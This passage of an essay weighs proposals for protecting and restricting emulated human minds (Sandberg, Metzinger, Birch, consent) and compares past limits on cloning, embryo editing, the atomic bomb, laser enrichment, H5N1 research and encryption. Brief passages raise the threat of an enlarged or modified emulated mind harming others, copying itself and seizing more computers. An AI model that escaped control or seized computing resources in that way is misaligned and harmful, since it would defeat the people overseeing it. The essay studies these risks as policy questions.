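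Many things can happen to an emulation that could never happen to the original. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg worries that someone could copy, edit or instantly erase emulated people, and that they might have no guarantee of a body. They might also want a right to run in real time, so that they could take part in ordinary society. Pausing the volunteer for a month has no close equivalent in medicine. A coma would affect her friendships similarly but her brain differently. Once the engineers have doubled her cortex, there is no original with a similar cortex to compare her with.

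One can reply that the analogy still sets a minimum, so a woman with twice the cortex should have at least the protection she had before, whatever else she may need. That seems right to me, but it protects her only after the dangerous step of enlarging her cortex. Sandberg's principle also concerns harm to the subject, whereas Byrnes worries about what the enlarged mind might do to everyone else. An experiment that doubled the cortex of a volunteer and left her happy could satisfy the principle and still be disastrous for others.

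The other obvious objection is that an emulation may feel nothing, in which case researchers would be giving up useful experiments for the sake of a program. For mice, protecting emulations that feel nothing would slow some research. Failing to protect ones that do feel could mean torturing an animal thousands of times, because experiments on software are so easy to repeat. I think that asymmetry justifies the principle even for someone who considers it quite unlikely that emulations feel anything.

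### A ban on artificial consciousness until 2050

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, wants research to stop much earlier. *Artificial Suffering* (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He had lectured on the idea at the European Parliament in 2017, and *Should we fear* (2018) put a version of the proposal to EU politicians and urged them to learn the difference between artificial intelligence and artificial consciousness.

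Metzinger argues that nobody should risk a large increase in the world's suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines might one day outnumber people, so their suffering could be enormous and impossible to undo. Nobody can calculate this risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to hardware other than brains. Metzinger thinks it is wrong to run such a large risk without being able to calculate it.

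He also proposes four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that pain can be *its* pain.
- Some of its states are negative, in the sense that it wants them to end.
- It experiences these states as simply real and can't step back from them as representations. He calls this transparency.

He doesn't claim that these are sufficient. But a faithful emulation of the volunteer would copy whatever in her brain produced the last three, so if software can be conscious, she can suffer. The moratorium would therefore prohibit running her at all, and the question of her cortex would not arise.

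Metzinger notes that blocking any one of the conditions for suffering prevents it, and considers designing machines without the fourth. An engineer who took this seriously might edit the volunteer so that she could no longer have negative states. By his theory this would be kind, but it would also replace some of the drives that made her trustworthy, since a person who can't feel bad about anything probably can't feel guilty either. Anyone who cares about both suffering and safety has to choose between not running her and running her while she can still suffer.

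*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error, one it considers common in discussions of AI. The objection is presumably that it makes no sense to attribute suffering to machines, because suffering belongs to living creatures. If so, it is stronger against language models than against emulations, which would reproduce the workings of the only kind of system we know can suffer. Metzinger could also answer that uncertainty is enough for his argument, since he claims only that nobody knows conscious machines won't exist.

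The word "knowingly" creates a more practical difficulty. If the engineers sincerely believe, as Flux does, that no program can have a mind, they would not be knowingly risking anything, and the ban would bind only the researchers who already worry about what they are doing. A regulator could fix this by asking what an informed person ought to have suspected, as negligence law often does.

If Metzinger's proposed ban ended on schedule in 2050, it would mostly cover years in which nobody could emulate a person, even on Schons's optimistic forecast, although it might well prevent emulations of mice. Metzinger allows for the ban to be extended, or repealed early if the science improves. He admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering may also be the research that first creates it.

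### Rules that run ahead of the technology

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposes something less drastic in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He thinks rules on possibly sentient AI should go further than today's technology would justify, to account for how it could credibly develop. He favours licensing companies whose work might create sentient AI, even by accident, and requiring them to accept a code of practice.

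Schons's central forecast is that the first human emulation would come about ten years after a convincing mouse emulation. Under Birch's principle, governments would use that time to decide what the volunteer's company may do, while the evidence from mice is good and no company yet depends on the answer. If governments waited for the first emulated person, officials would be writing the rules while her owners were already making money from her.

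The best objection is that several legislatures have already acted too early and arguably made things worse. The Regulatory Review calls the state personhood laws premature and too categorical, and *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* argues that a statute on consciousness doesn't change the facts and sets a precedent that later lawmakers may find hard to revisit. The survey found virtually no organized opposition to these bills and little input from experts. Early rules attract the few people who already feel strongly about the issue, and they may be wrong.

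The Regulatory Review objects that each law denying legal personhood closes the question for good. That goes a bit far, since a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, but until it does, Utah's courts must obey that state's law however good the evidence becomes. Requiring a company to get a licence before it doubles an emulated person's cortex closes off much less, because a licence can expire after five years and an official can refuse the next one.

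Licensing has drawbacks that Birch's critics could stress more. Regulators need to read the plans, so licensing would spread knowledge of the most dangerous methods to at least a few more people, who might leak them. A country with no licensing scheme would also attract companies that wanted to avoid one.

### Consent before the scan

All these proposals rely on consent at some point, and the volunteer did sign a consent form. One can argue that the form covers everything that follows, because she understood the plan, the emulation remembers agreeing to it, and people often make binding choices about their own future. In a living will, for example, people set out how doctors should treat them if they can no longer speak.

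The comparison to a living will weakens the company's case, though. Doctors consult a living will because the patient can't speak, and the emulated volunteer can. Research subjects under the Common Rule may also withdraw at any time. Her signature seems a reasonable basis for starting the emulation, when there is nobody yet to ask, but a poor one for operating on her two years later. By then she knows what life as software is like, which she couldn't have known when she signed.

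So the engineers should ask her. Unfortunately, they can ask as often as they want. If she refuses, they can restore the copy they saved that morning and put the question another way. Suppose she has a 5 percent chance of agreeing each time, depending on her mood, the wording and some noise in the simulation. After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one yes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

The copy who says yes has no memory of the refusals, and she may mean it completely.

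A decent engineer wouldn't do this, but the volunteer can't tell whether her engineers are decent. *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) argues that concerns about the vulnerability of emulated minds are more about institutional design than individual ethics. In her case, that might mean an outside body that records every restart and treats her first answer as final. It would have to control the computers closely enough to know that nobody was running an unrecorded copy, which would be hard for an ethics board to do.

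Even this wouldn't settle the matter once there are many copies of her. If the company honestly asks every copy, enlarges only those who agree and makes its next batch from them, the kind of selection Shulman describes will gradually produce copies who say yes, even though the company never overrules a refusal.

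## How earlier limits on research and publication held

No law yet covers what a company may do to an emulated person, so evidence on whether such a law would work has to come from limits on other kinds of research. Byrnes finds the record discouraging. In his 2026 exchange with Benson-Tilsen, who hopes that treaties and stigma could delay AGI, he wrote that it is legal everywhere on Earth to do basic research that might lead to cheap uranium enrichment or to "super-plagues" made in a garage, and that nobody has ever had the job of checking. He added that the US once put export controls on an algorithm, but they were "totally ineffective" and the courts struck them down as unconstitutional.

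He is mostly right about basic research. But the export controls had more effect than he suggests, and no final ruling struck them down. He also leaves out human cloning, where restraint has held for more than 20 years.

### Human cloning

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell, and governments soon worried about cloned people. Britain made reproductive cloning illegal in November 2001, according to the Progress Educational Trust, and France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty that year. Hardly any government wanted cloned babies, but as Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005) explains, they disagreed on whether to ban cloning embryos for research too. On 8 March 2005, after four years of argument, the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations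 Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* counts 87 countries for it and 34 against, although other reports give 84 for.

An agreement on modifying emulated minds could fail in the same way. Most governments might accept that nobody should remove an emulated person's conscience, but disagree about emulated mice or a partial emulation that helps stroke patients.

National laws against human cloning have held anyway. In December 2002, a company called Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never let independent scientists test her DNA, and nobody since has produced good evidence of a human clone. The difficulty of cloning may be part of the reason. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts, so a similar effort in people would have needed hundreds of eggs and probably caused many miscarriages. But Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggests that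 a determined clinic might now succeed with people. There is no sign that one has tried, so the taboo itself seems to have some effect.

The restraint on human cloning has never been tested by a large financial incentive. A cloned baby earns the cloner very little, whereas a company that doubled an emulated programmer's cortex might gain a workforce. A clone would also be easier to detect, because it would have a birth certificate and look like the person cloned, while a modified emulation could run unnoticed in a data centre.

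### He Jiankui and the embryo-editing companies

In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A 2003 Chinese guideline already forbade what he did, but it specified no charge or sentence for breaking it, according to Zou, Li and Tao (2025) in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. The authorities found that his team had also falsified paperwork, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientist Behind First CRISPR-Modified Babies Sentenced to Three Years in Prison*.

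Prosecutors had to use a law against practising medicine without a licence. On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. MIT Technology Review reported that he was also banned for life from reproductive medicine. The court confirmed that a third edited baby had been born. The scientist was free by April 2022, according to an update to Makowski's *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail*.

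China and Japan wrote proper penalties only after the breach. China made implanting edited embryos a crime from 1 March 2021, according to *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*. Japan had a ban without penalties, and its parliament passed a law adding them on 17 July 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports that offenders will face up to ten years in prison, and UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing* (2026) says the penalties start in July 2027. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which none allowed heritable editing and 70 had clear policies against it.

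Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment, but several companies want to make it legal. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three startups that were considering in 2025 whether to edit embryos for pregnancies. One of them closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another, Origin Genomics. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie says she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to let US regulators consider such experiments. Her company tests its gene editors on cells from donated embryos and has not started a pregnancy.

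A rival, Preventive, has raised $30 million from backers who include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu* relays press reports that Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, although its founder says it currently has no plans to implant embryos. Before he co-founded the company, he estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. The legal scholar R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism".

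Scientific opinion has moved as well. In 2015, a Chinese team edited human embryos that could never have developed, and *Nature* and *Science* both rejected the paper. According to Zou and colleagues, other groups published more than ten papers on editing human embryos within five years, and the practice is no longer controversial in many countries. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

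A taboo on modifying emulated minds could weaken through similar steps. Researchers already silence neurons in fly models. They might next enlarge an emulated mouse's cortex, then repair an emulated patient's memory with her consent, and then improve a healthy person's. Each change would seem small compared with the one before. Benson-Tilsen co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes human genetic engineering, so he is helping to weaken stigma in that field while he wants it to hold for AGI. This is consistent if AGI is far more dangerous than edited children, but it suggests that a taboo is hard to keep once thoughtful people see a benefit in breaking it.

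Restraint looks more achievable for embryo editing than for emulation, for two reasons. An edited child takes nine months to be born and decades to grow up, so nobody can try a thousand variants and keep the ten best, as a developer might with emulations. Also, the world learned about the edited twins largely because the scientist wanted recognition, whereas a company with a better emulated programmer could sell the software it wrote without revealing how it was made.

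### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of a large secret project. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. The US tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one just over four years later, on 29 August 1949.

Secrecy can't explain most of that gap. In June 1945, about six weeks before the American test, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Byrnes's estimate adds how long a secret lasts to how long outsiders then need to catch up, and this secret leaked before the bomb was tested. The Soviets still needed four years because they had to find uranium and build reactors to turn it into plutonium. Their first production reactor didn't start until June 1948. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and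 the Bomb* (1994), estimated that spying saved the Soviet project one to two years, so perfect secrecy might have stretched the gap to five or six.

The attempt at secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist to American bomb research. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions, but a French group published anyway. American physicists did stop in 1940. Two years later, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from the journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. If emulation researchers suddenly stopped publishing, that could be just as revealing.

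The four-year gap is therefore a poor guide to how long a leaked emulation method would take to spread. Someone who obtained the brain's learning rules and wanted to build brain-like AGI would need chips, which they could rent, rather than uranium mines and reactors. The bomb is a better comparison for the first emulation of a person, because a rival who stole every document would still have to build tens of thousands of microscopes and scan a brain.

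### Laser enrichment and private ideas

One can check Byrnes's uranium example against SILEX, a process that uses lasers to enrich uranium. According to the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001), an Australian company had been developing it since 1992 and in 1996 sold an American firm the rights to evaluate and develop it further. In June 2001, the department classified parts of the process as Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets.

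This was unusual because the US government can normally classify only information that it owns or controls. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* explains that the Atomic Energy Act instead covers "all" information on nuclear weapons and related matters that officials haven't declassified, whoever thought of it. Secrecy News (2001) suggests that if a private citizen sketched a bomb design on a napkin, the government could claim a right to seize the napkin. Secrecy News later learned that the department had classified at least one other private enrichment technology besides SILEX.

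So somebody in the US does sometimes check. But the notice restricts information and doesn't require anyone to stop the research, which continued. When Hoy (2013), an Australian television reporter, visited the Sydney laboratory, his crew was not allowed to film the lasers. US regulators licensed a SILEX plant in North Carolina even though arms-control groups, including the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the process might help nuclear weapons spread. Specialists disagreed about how serious the danger was. According to Laser Focus World's *LASER ISOTOPE SEPARATION*, Greenpeace gave a similar warning in 2004, but a Los Alamos report the next year expressed doubt about it because the process couldn't then make much weapons-grade uranium.

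Byrnes's claim that such research is legal everywhere is right for most of the world, but Iran is an exception. In 2006 a UN Security Council resolution ordered it to suspend all enrichment work, including research and development. New Paradigms Forum's *From Rags to Enriches*, a commentary on laser enrichment, argues that Iran's laser programme broke that order. The resolution lapsed in 2016. Britain, France and Germany triggered its return in September 2025, although Iran disputes that it is in force.

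A government that wanted to treat the brain's learning rules like SILEX would probably need a new law. Secrecy News names only two US laws that extend national security controls to private information, the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The second works through patent applications. Nobody has tested either law in court on constitutional grounds.

In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the appeal became pointless when someone else published the information. The dispute concerned facts that the Federation of American Scientists describes as already classified, not a new invention. SILEX was easier to protect, partly because its owners also wanted to keep it from competitors. A university laboratory that worked out how synapses learn would instead want to publish its findings.

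### Bird flu and the garage

Flu researchers had a more direct dispute about publication. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference that he had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus rarely passes between people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had done similar work with a hybrid virus. In December, a US biosecurity board asked both groups to publish without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dual Use Research*, the board's findings are only advisory, but the journals held the papers back.

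In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to just over a year, and nobody is known to have broken it. The limit on publication ended much sooner. Officials found no workable way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. In late March, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed its position, voting unanimously to allow publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to allow Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

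This is the best evidence that a field as small as emulation could restrain itself for a while. But the flu scientists depended on public money and high-containment laboratories, and anyone who ignored the pause risked losing both. A private emulation company wouldn't face that risk. Holding back a few details may also be less useful than it sounds, since other virologists had already learned from the conference talk that the flu experiment worked.

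Byrnes's claim about home-made plagues is correct for much of the enabling research, but it would be wrong about the plagues themselves. In the US, anyone who keeps a pathogen on the government's list of dangerous agents must register, even if they keep it in a garage, and failing to register can bring five years in prison. Developing any pathogen as a weapon can bring a life sentence. Zou and colleagues add that the US National Institutes of Health require institutions that work with recombinant DNA to have biosafety committees.

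Rules based on a list of known agents may not cover a virus that nobody has made before, and funding rules don't apply to people who pay for their own work. The US paused funding for some experiments that make pathogens more dangerous from 2014 to 2017, and an executive order of May 2025 suspended it again until officials had written a new policy. The order required only that officials develop a strategy for privately funded work. Cheaper DNA synthesis would help a great many people do such experiments, and research on making it cheaper remains legal almost everywhere.

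Even committee approval may not be a reliable safeguard. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* reports that a hospital ethics committee approved the trial, which tested a treatment and did not involve editing embryos, despite insufficient evidence that it was safe.

### Encryption

The algorithm in Byrnes's example encrypts messages. In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1994, officials let the engineer Phil Karn export a book of encryption code but not a disk with the same code. By then, people abroad were using PGP, an email-encryption program that Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996. Supporters later exported a new version of PGP as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned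 back into working software. If the controls were meant to keep the method inside the US, they failed completely.

Export controls on encryption weakened mass-market products for years, even though any determined user could get strong encryption. The browser company Netscape offered 128-bit keys in the United States but only 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in August 1995 a French computer scientist, Damien Doligez, tried enough of them to break one message in about eight days. As late as 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many websites fall back to the weak keys that the controls had required.

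The court record is also less clear-cut than Byrnes suggests. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal district judge ruled the licensing system unconstitutional, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one. But the full appeals court decided to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government loosened the rules in January 2000, before any rehearing, and a judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003.

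Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption code on his course website, lost his challenge to the export controls in district court in 1998. In April 2000, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to express ideas. The court did not strike down the controls, but sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new export rules. The controls ended mostly because the government relaxed them, under pressure from the lawsuits and from software companies that were losing sales.

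An American ban on publishing the brain's learning rules would probably face the same constitutional argument, since researchers would write the rules as equations or code. Emulation companies might also lobby against a ban, as software companies did. The comparison is weaker for a complete emulated person, because almost anyone with a computer could run PGP, but an early emulation would need a large data centre.

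### Emulation on the same four features

Four features seem to explain much of how well these limits held: the cost of the equipment, how easily outsiders can see the work, the commercial reward, and whether one publication lets others repeat the work. The entries for emulation are estimates, and they take up three rows because its features change a great deal between the first scan and what people might do afterwards.

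| Work | Equipment | Visibility | Commercial reward | Repeatable from one publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Fertility laboratory | High after a birth | Small | Partly, with skilled staff |
| Edited babies | Fertility laboratory; cheap edits | Low unless someone talks | Possibly large | Largely |
| Atomic bomb | Reactors or enrichment plants | High | Small outside government contracts | No, because the material is scarce |
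| H5N1 experiments | High-containment laboratory | Low outside a small field | Small | Largely, by trained virologists |
| Encryption | Ordinary computer | Almost none | Large | Yes |
| First human emulation | Vast numbers of microscopes, plus a data centre | High | Very large | No, because others must scan a brain |
| Modifying a finished emulation | Data centre at first, less later | Low | Very large | Yes, if the emulation itself leaks |
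| Brain-like AGI from published learning rules | Unknown, perhaps far cheaper | Low | Very large | Probably |

If governments wanted to limit the first human emulation, inspectors could probably enforce the limit by counting microscopes, much as nuclear inspectors count centrifuges. A limit on modification would be harder to enforce, because engineers could modify an emulated person on the same computers they use to run her for ordinary work. Once the learning rules are public, a limit on brain-like AGI would be more like the encryption controls, except that early developers might still need enough chips to attract attention.

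Encryption is the only precedent that combines a very large private reward with work that outsiders can't see and that people can repeat by copying a file, and controls failed to contain the method. Embryo editing may come closer to this combination if the companies find paying customers in a country that allows the procedure.

The table doesn't show how much harm a single breach can do. One scientist broke the ban on edited babies, but the ban can still count as a success because he edited three children and nobody seems to have followed him. A moratorium on modifying emulated minds could also be broken only once and still fail, if the modified mind could copy itself and seize more computers.
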